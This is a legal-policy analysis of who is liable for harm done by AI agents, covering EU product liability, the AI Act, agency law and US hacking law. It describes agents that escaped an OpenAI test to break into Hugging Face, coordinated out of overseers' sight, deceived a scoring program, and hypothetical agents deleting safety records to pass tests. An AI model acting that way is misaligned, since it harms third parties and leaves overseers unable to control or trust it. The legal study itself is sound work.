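*Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent harms people, but not if it only loses them money. Privacy breaches and discrimination also fall outside the Directive, although other laws may cover them.

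If an agent attacks a company's servers, the company therefore cannot claim for repairs, staff time or lost business. A company can pursue an injured person's claim if it has taken that claim over, as an insurer might after paying her, but the claim does not cover the company's own losses.

This ground alone would bar Hugging Face from claiming. Its individual users could in principle do slightly better, because a hobbyist could claim the cost of restoring a personal project if an agent destroyed his only copy. But the agents are known to have obtained private data, and the recitals distinguish a data leak from the destruction of data.

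OpenAI would have other defences. The new rules would not apply, because it released nothing involved in the attack after 8 December 2026. Even if they did, a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service (first used commercially in the EU). That defence covers the internal research model that most of the attackers ran. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI could argue that the version that attacked Hugging Face was not the one it sold, because it had removed many of the safeguards for the test.

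That leaves national law on contract and negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have helped any victim, including companies, by requiring disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume some causal links. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Some members of the European Parliament want it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports an October debate in which Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She is right that there are many rules, but a fine under the AI Act does not compensate the victim. Italy has acted on its own through a decree, in force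 since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system rights to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

### How the AI Act uses purpose

The AI Act applies mostly before any harm has happened. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. The amended text, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program for sorting job applications is therefore generally subject to the high-risk duties, while one for sorting holiday photographs is not, even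 if both contain the same model.

One of the Act's two concepts for systems that people use in other ways is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a busy recruiter may reject everyone below a certain score although the instructions require her to read each application. The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse.

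A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A company that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as having a general chatbot rank job applicants.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists new prohibitions that apply from 2 December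 2026.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. For almost a year after the Directive's rules start to apply, claimants won't be able to rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties. They may never be able to do so if an agent's stated purpose keeps it out of the high-risk class.

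#### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, classified systems by their use. After ChatGPT was released, legislators added separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, because a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and find flaws in software has no single purpose by which to classify it.

Providers must document a model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of where a model is used or what task someone gives it.

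A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, covers the part on who inside the company manages systemic risk. A provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. In Bovens's terms, this identifies in advance who can be called on to explain, and nobody would need to show that those people had chosen the task that went wrong.

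### Harm during testing

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model's release. It also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Both exemptions make sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, but the Hugging Face incident began in a test.

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI for information about the incident, and asked Anthropic, another AI developer, about similar ones. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Some legal experts think the testing exemption covers all of these incidents, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees. The official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but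 says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The official's position is sensible as policy but hard to find in the Act's text. Neither exemption mentions escapes. The testing exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the break-in doesn't fit that definition. This exclusion also depends on intended purpose, so it is least useful when an agent has abandoned the purpose it was given.

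The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exemption covers testing "prior to" release and OpenAI had already released that model. If it was available in the EU, its provider already had duties there. The sceptical lawyers seem to have the stronger case on the internal research model, which did most of the damage.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act. If it does, it can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales.

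The exemption requires researchers to follow other EU law, and a company can still be liable for carelessness. But if the exemption applies, a developer can run its most dangerous experiments before the model-level duties begin.

### Does intended purpose fail for agents?

In *Mind the Gap* (2026), postgraduate researchers Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's "foundational flaw" is its reliance on a static intended purpose. An agent works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Since the route isn't fixed, they say, every intermediate step is "inherently unforeseeable" to the developer. They also think the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when one company takes another's open model, puts it in such a loop and connects it to a live database.

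The first argument goes too far. A developer may not know which command an agent will run next but can still foresee that an agent with access to a database might delete something. Osmond and Jego come close to admitting this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the instructions and tools a developer provides strictly limit what an agent can do. But this overstates how well those limits hold, as shown by the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment.

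Their second argument leaves out the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. A company that builds an agent around another company's model can therefore be the provider of the agent, while the other company remains the provider of the model. Both have duties, even if it is hard to tell which of them caused a particular failure.

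The argument is stronger when the system changes its own purpose. Suppose the maintenance agent finds that repairs are slow because the software company is short of engineers, so it starts ranking job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, but the agent's provider sold it for maintaining software, and nobody at the company has decided to use it for anything else. The rules on misuse don't fit well, because they mostly concern what people do with a system.

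If the agent has an open mandate to improve the business, the company probably can't avoid the rules so easily, because it authorised the agent to find its own uses. If the agent's task was to fix tests, the rules do leave a gap. That gap closes when someone notices the ranking and lets it continue, because the company is then using the system for recruitment. By then, the agent may have rejected a hundred people without any of the checks the Act requires beforehand.

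The Act's duties on general-purpose models partly fill this gap. A provider that has to test a powerful model for dangerous behaviour can't excuse itself by saying that hacking was never the model's purpose. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes any malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, whatever the system was for. But the heavier duties apply only to the most capable models and are aimed at large-scale risks, so they would hardly cover a hundred unfair rejections at one software company.

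Another answer is for the provider to declare a broad purpose. If it says its agent can do any office work, recruitment is included from the start, and the provider has to meet the high-risk duties or exclude that use. This would stop a provider from advertising an agent as able to do everything while describing it in the technical documents as a note-taking tool, because the Act's definition of purpose covers both advertising and technical documents. But a broad purpose is a poor standard for testing. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and no test could establish how well an agent does "any office work".

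A broad intended purpose works better in product liability. The more a company says its agent can do, the more situations in which the public is entitled to expect it to be safe, and a court only needs to examine the situation in which the agent hurt the claimant. The European test of defectiveness is also directly about safety, with intended purpose as one factor among several, so a self-set task weakens it much less than it weakens the AI Act's classification.

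### The maintenance agent under both laws

Suppose the software company and its customers are in the EU, and everything happens under the new rules.

In (a), the nightly tests overload the database and the shops lose their overnight orders. The task was fixed and the fault is obvious, but the shops can't get compensation under the Directive because they lost professional data and money. Nor can the shop in (b) that the agent's new code charges twice. Maintaining an ordering system isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the company has no high-risk duties in either case.

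In (c) the agent deletes the allergy note and the bakery's customer ends up in hospital. This is the only clear departure of the four, and the one where the Directive helps most. The customer is an individual with a physical injury, so it doesn't matter that the destroyed records were for professional use. She can claim against the software company, which makes the ordering system and still controls it. If a different company developed the agent, she could also claim against that developer, since an agent that destroys safety information to pass a test is arguably defective. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The developer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the software company for giving the agent access to live data.

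She still has to show that the baker would have read the note. The AI Act does not help her prove the defect, because an ordering system is not in the high-risk class even when it holds information that people's lives depend on.

The price rise in (d) costs the shops money, so again they have no claim under the Directive. Setting the price of ordering software is also not a high-risk use. If the agent publishes false accusations against a competitor's founder, he can't claim for damage to his reputation, though he could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness. The AI LEAD Act would also cover damage to his reputation if he could prove that the agent had a defective design or that its developer had been careless.

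## Does a company answer for an AI agent that goes beyond its assignment?

If a careless human engineer, rather than an AI agent, had deleted the bakery customer's allergy note, the customer could claim against the software company without proving that the company itself had done anything wrong. Under the rule of *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for the torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. This rule is part of agency law, which governs what one person does on another's behalf. The AI industry also uses the word "agent", but it isn't obvious that agency law applies to AI agents.

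### Authority and frolics

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow. Under this definition, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

Say the software company employs a sales manager and tells her she can offer discounts of up to 10%. That is her *actual authority*, which covers whatever she reasonably believes the company wants, given what it has told her. If she offers a shop 20%, she has exceeded it. The company may still have to honour the deal, because it gave her the job title and a shopkeeper could reasonably take that to mean she sets discounts. This is *apparent authority*. The shopkeeper's belief has to rest on something the company did, so the manager's own assurance isn't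 enough.

If a programmer with no role in sales promises the shop a 20% discount, the company can refuse to honour it. But if the company learns the terms and still takes the shop's money, it has *ratified* the promise, and the law treats the promise as though the company had authorised it from the start.

An employer's vicarious liability depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down, and the master argued that the cart was not supposed to be in that street. The judge told the jury that the master had to pay if the servant had taken a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

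An employer can't escape liability for an employee's act just by forbidding it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. One of them pulled across the path of a rival, and the company had to pay for the damage because he had done it to win passengers for his employer. In 2020, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The court reasoned that he was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing its business.

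If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been human employees, most would probably have been closer to the bus driver, because they used a method OpenAI had forbidden but were still trying to do well at the work it had given them. The agents that abandoned their own tasks to help the group look more like employees on a frolic. If the frolic rule applied to software, OpenAI would have its best defence against liability for the agents whose behaviour was most alarming.

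### Software as an instrument

American law doesn't seem to let a company escape responsibility by saying its AI agent went beyond its assignment. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent. The law firm concludes that a company can't say its agent went off on a frolic, "because legally it is just your tool doing your bidding."

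Treating an AI agent as the company's instrument helps injured people less than it appears to. The Restatement's 2006 commentary compares a program that malfunctions in an unexpected way with any other malfunctioning instrument. If a rung of the company's ladder snaps and injures a passer-by, the company isn't automatically liable. She has to prove that the company was careless with the ladder, or make a product liability claim against the manufacturer. "Doing your bidding" also fairly describes a program that runs the nightly tests, but it doesn't fit an agent that does something nobody told it to do.

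The frolic defence applies only to vicarious liability, which requires an employee or agent who has committed a tort. If software can't be an agent in the legal sense, it can't go on a frolic, but there is also no wrongdoer for whom the company could be vicariously liable.

If a human engineer deletes her allergy note, the bakery's customer has to prove that the engineer was careless, but if an AI agent deletes it, she has to prove that the company was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising the agent. A company that took every reasonable precaution would lose the first case and win the second. It can therefore reduce what it owes for the same mistake by replacing the engineer with an agent. Product liability may help her, but it rarely helps someone who lost only money.

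### Contracts that no person read

Contract law dealt with software acting alone much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human reviews it. If a shop's ordering program buys 40 crates of flour from a wholesaler's program, the shop can't refuse to pay on the ground that no human reviewed the order.

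An electronic agent under this law is an automated tool, not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The drafters assumed that it could act only within its preset programming. In their commentary, they also recognised that later programs might act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt the rules if that happened.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether trades between computer programs were binding. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, a trader's program had sold a digital currency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the trader's programmer had known and believed, mainly when he wrote the program. Since he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake, Quoine was wrong to cancel. That approach suits a program that always follows its programmer's rules,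 but it would be less useful for an agent with an open mandate, whose makers may never have thought about prices.

Companies can also divide the risk by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A term like this can decide which of the two companies bears a loss, but it can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it.

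### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the anti-discrimination laws applied to the employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat that delegation differently when software, rather than a person, did the rejecting.

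The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, so the judge did not need to treat the software as an agent. The claims that went ahead included disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects and doesn't require intent to discriminate. A court could use the same approach when a business hands part of its work to an AI provider. It wouldn't help much when a business runs the agent itself, because there is no second company to treat as the agent. Mobley still has to prove his case, since the judge decided only that he had alleged enough to continue.

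### Is the comparison with human agents useful?

Kolt thinks agency law and the economics of delegation can help people govern AI agents even where they don't supply a rule of liability. He borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Can the agent sell on any website? Must it tell the user what it is doing, or ask before taking certain steps? Can it hand part of the work to another agent? Employers have faced these questions with human agents for centuries, and Kolt groups them under information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation.

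An employer can pay commission to align a salesperson's interests with its own, monitor what the salesperson does, and sue if things go wrong. Kolt argues that these methods may work badly for AI agents that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways nobody can interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and to assign liability for them.

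*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that the comparison with human agents is misleading for several reasons. An AI system can't consent to a relationship or hold property, so it can't owe a legal duty. It also has no single principal, because one company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the software around it, and the user then gives it instructions. The developer's instructions generally override the user's for safety reasons, so the agent can't give the user the undivided loyalty that agency law requires. The threat of liability, which deters misconduct by human agents, also has no effect on a model.

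The paper imagines a literary agency called LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. An author might think of the AI as her agent, or as a subagent working under LitAI. According to the paper, the only plausible view is that LitAI is her agent and takes full responsibility for what its AI does. This idea, the most useful in the paper, is close to the approach in *Mobley*. But it doesn't settle who is responsible to the publishers if the AI insults them or reads their private emails.

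Some of the objections are weaker. A human lawyer also refuses unlawful instructions from a client, and this isn't considered disloyal. The paper says that AI agents have no self-interest and follow only the rules that people impose on them, but that is hard to reconcile with agents that deceived a scoring program to protect their scores. Whether or not this behavior counts as self-interest, it creates the kind of problem agency law developed to handle.

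US Senator Mark Warner wants to create a duty of loyalty by statute. A summary of his draft bill, the *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), describes agents that act loyally for their users in shopping, social media and banking. The duty could protect users from an assistant that secretly favours its provider's partners, but it would do little for Hugging Face, which was not a user.

### Intention in computer-access law

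A human who broke into Hugging Face's servers would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), someone suing over such a break-in must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. Private claimants generally also need losses of at least $5,000. The Act's lesser offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access.

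California's version, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, generally requires a person to act "knowingly" and without permission. Unlike the federal law, parts of it also cover someone who knowingly causes another's computer to be accessed, which matters for agents.

Dickinson Wright thinks intent is the hard part, since a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. At Hugging Face, some of the agents' written reasoning showed that they had recognized the limit they were crossing. If a human employee had written the same words, the law would normally attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. But that rule is also part of agency law, and if the agent is only an instrument, it has no knowledge for a court to attribute to anyone.

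### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST tries to prove knowledge in two ways. It alleges that the AI agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused that access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

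The allegation about the agents has better evidence but a less certain legal basis. LASST can quote the agents' own records, but a court would have to accept that a program can know something and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's. California's ban on blaming the AI only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove the mental state that the hacking law requires.

The allegation about people is legally conventional but harder to prove. Willful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in May give this claim some support, but someone can know that agents have got onto the internet without knowing that they are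 entering another company's servers. LASST also relies on OpenAI's decisions to turn off cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. Those decisions may show that OpenAI was careless or even reckless, but without more evidence they don't show that anyone deliberately avoided finding out what the agents were doing.

California's hacking law lets owners and lessees of computers bring private claims, but LASST doesn't own any of the computers that the agents attacked. LASST is therefore suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, explains that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group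 over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, these resources were used to educate regulators, civil society and the public.

That argument has some legal support. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law because the association had diverted staff time to respond to the insurer's policy. That time had to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI may reply that a group like LASST educates regulators about AI incidents anyway.

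LASST wants an injunction and no damages. Part of the injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If the court granted only that part, OpenAI could say after the next escape that it hadn't known, and the parties would again be arguing about what it knew. The request to stop unfair business practices is more useful because a practice can be unfair even if nobody intended the harm, and an order could specify how OpenAI has to isolate its tests. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

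### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

On August 3, 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, for what an autonomous agent does. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, answered part of that question the next day. It was the first federal appeals court to do so, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

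Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and then sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March. She relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a customer's permission for the assistant to enter her Amazon account wasn't enough once Amazon had objected.

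The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because it thought the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the process. When a customer asks for an item, Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court said the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user and Perplexity.

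The assistant itself could not be the one with access either. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and it relied on the rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It reached the same result under California's law, which it read as still focused on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

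The court ruled only on access under the hacking laws, and only on the facts before it. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court also didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had shown enough loss, or whether a developer could ever control an agent so closely that the developer would itself be accessing a computer. Amazon can still try to prove its case at trial.

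Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

The ruling helps OpenAI less than it helps Perplexity. If whoever uses a tool is the one accessing the computer, OpenAI is the obvious candidate in the Hugging Face case, because it both developed and used the test agents. But Perplexity's customers had asked to go to Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to go to Hugging Face. The court didn't decide who accesses a computer when an agent picks the target itself, and it had no reason to examine intent. Its ruling also doesn't bind the state court hearing LASST's case, even on the meaning of California's law.

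### Doing without the agent's intention

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that where liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having an AI system do the act. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose using objective standards instead. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and require reasonable care. Either standard applies to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system, and requires them to reduce its risks to a reasonable level.

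For the Hugging Face incident, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to keep hacking agents out of other people's computers, regardless of what any agent wrote in its reasoning. A hacking claim would then be very close to a negligence claim, which is a sensible way to decide who pays but harder to accept as a basis for sending people to prison. Participants in an October 2026 panel for congressional staff (Keith 2026, *Panel*) warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law, although some criminal statutes allow liability for recklessness.

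The alternative is to infer an intention from the agent's behaviour and attribute it to the company, as LASST's first allegation does. A court could consider whether the agent had noticed a limit, looked for a way round it, and tried to hide what it did. This has the advantage of separating a deliberate break-in from an accident, such as an agent following a broken link into a private database.

But the agents' written reasoning isn't always reliable. The agent that treated another agent's "GO" as permission would look innocent on this test, even though it ran the same kind of code on the same company's servers. Companies would also have a reason to stop recording their agents' reasoning, because a court could use the records to convict them. Objective standards avoid both problems, and a claimant can still use the records to show which precautions would have worked.

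### The proposed federal law and Executive Order 14409

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour. OpenAI was testing for hacking, so it could hardly say it had no reason to know, and the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

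The standard for operators, who run the agents, is less clear. MeriTalk says it applies to those who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss, which makes the agent the reckless party. Hawley's own outline, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A prosecutor can prove that a person took a risk she knew about, but a court would have to decide what recklessness means for a program before a prosecutor could prove it.

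The bill would also let the US and state attorneys general sue to stop hacking by agents, avoiding LASST's difficulty over its right to sue. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Prison is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable precautions, since ordinary carelessness usually leads only to damages. A prison sentence would be easier to justify if prosecutors had to show that an executive knew of the danger and ignored it.

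President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted hacking and fraud under existing laws, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order creates no new offence. The clause quoted in Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* covers anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including by "employing AI agents" to take data that someone then uses unlawfully.

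Those words describe a criminal who sends an agent to steal data. They are a poor fit for an agent that departs from its task, because a company that gives its agent a lawful task isn't obviously employing it to do something else. Prosecutors would also still have to prove the intent that existing laws require. The order unsurprisingly doesn't deal with this problem, since it came out five weeks before the agents' test began.

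### The deletion and the price rise

A human engineer who deleted the records in (c) would be doing his employer's work by a forbidden method, like the bus driver who obstructed his rival. The company would be vicariously liable for him, but not for the agent. No hacking law applies to the agent's deletion either, because the company had given the agent access to its own database.

Now suppose that the agent restores the records instead of deleting them. It finds the bakery's password in an old email, logs in to the bakery's computer and copies the missing details. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, the software company might be the one that accessed the computer, since it was using the tool. But nobody at the company intended that access, so a federal claim would probably fail. If the bakery paid a technician $1,200 to investigate and had no other losses, its losses would also fall short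 of the $5,000 threshold. The proposed Act might apply to the company if it knew that its agent tended to use passwords it found and kept running the agent without any safeguard.

For the price rise in (d), it makes little difference whether a court treats the agent as an employee or a tool. An employee with an open mandate would hardly be acting outside her job if she changed the price, and a company that uses a tool to send out prices has to honour them. If shops accept the new price and the company keeps the money, it can't later disown the deal.

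Suppose the agent instead cuts a $100 monthly subscription to $1, and 300 shops sign up for a year. The contracts are worth $3,600 in total, not the $360,000 the company expected. The company will probably have to honour them unless the shops knew or should have known that the price was a mistake, and many of them probably should have known.

The false accusations against a competitor's founder are a harder case. If a human marketing manager published them to win customers, the company would be vicariously liable for the libel. When an agent publishes them, the founder has to show that the company itself was at fault. In the United States, a private individual generally needs to prove only negligence, so he could point to the company's decision to let the agent post without review. If he is a public figure, he has to prove that the publisher knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored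 the possibility. Nobody at the company had read it, so he will probably lose unless a court attributes the agent's knowledge to the company or finds that letting the agent post without review was itself reckless.

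## Can people oversee tasks they did not set?

A manager at the software company could have stopped the agent from publishing false accusations against the competitor's founder. She would have needed to know the post was waiting, have the time to read it and the authority to block it, and be able to tell that the company wouldn't want it published.

### What an overseer needs

Any overseer needs information about what the system is doing, time to consider it, authority to stop it, and a standard for judging it. The clinician in the hospital example has all four. She can see the scan and the proposed diagnosis, the patient hears nothing until she has finished, she can change the diagnosis, and she knows that the system is supposed to find out what is wrong with the patient.

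When an agent chooses its own steps, the overseer can still judge its work against the goal, but she needs more information and time to evaluate steps she didn't plan. If a maintenance agent rewrites the login page to fix a failing test on invoices, the engineer has to work out how the two are connected before she can tell whether the change is sensible.

When an agent departs from its assigned task, the person overseeing it mainly loses information about what it is doing. The engineer could say at once that the agent shouldn't delete customer records, but she isn't watching for a deletion because she had no reason to expect one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that agents may start secondary tasks or create further agents in ways that operators can't always see. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National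 Security Agency helped write this guidance.

An open mandate weakens the standard for judging an agent's actions. A manager may know everything about the agent's plan to raise prices and still not know whether to stop it, because the company only told the agent to improve the product. To decide, she has to work out what the company wants, which is the job the company gave the agent.

People keep their authority to stop an agent when it sets its own task, but they can't use that authority if they don't know there is anything to stop. The OpenAI leaders who didn't know about the agents' message board were in that position.

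### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank 200 job applications against a list of criteria. Later the company tells the agent to improve hiring as it sees fit, and the agent starts searching applicants' social media accounts.

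Under the first, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter needs a screen that shows her what the agent is doing.

The aim, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from using the system for its intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the provider sold the agent only for ranking applications, it could argue that the social media search was neither an intended use nor a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that it therefore had no duty to plan for anyone to oversee the search.

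The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. An agent with an open mandate therefore needs more oversight than one that only ranks applications. Before release, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. At that point, the provider can't know which tasks the agent will take up.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

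The person overseeing a system must understand what it can and can't do, and be able to spot unexpected behavior. If the system ranks workers, for example, she might notice that it puts every part-time worker near the bottom. Such problems are harder to spot when the system sets its own task and nobody knows what to expect from it.

(b) She must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Reading some applications before she sees their scores would help with this, but it wouldn't help her question whether the agent should be searching social media at all.

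(c) She must be able to interpret the output correctly. For example, a score of 70 may not mean a 70% chance that the applicant will do well. If the agent has taken actions of its own, she also needs to know why.

(d) She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. She can ignore a ranking, but nobody can take back an email the agent has sent to an applicant's current employer.

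(e) The person overseeing the system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Stopping a ranking halfway leaves an unfinished list, but stopping an agent while it moves records between databases could leave some records in neither. The provider therefore has to design a way to finish or undo the move.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people can check a match because they have a definite question to answer, which is whether the person identified is the person on the list.

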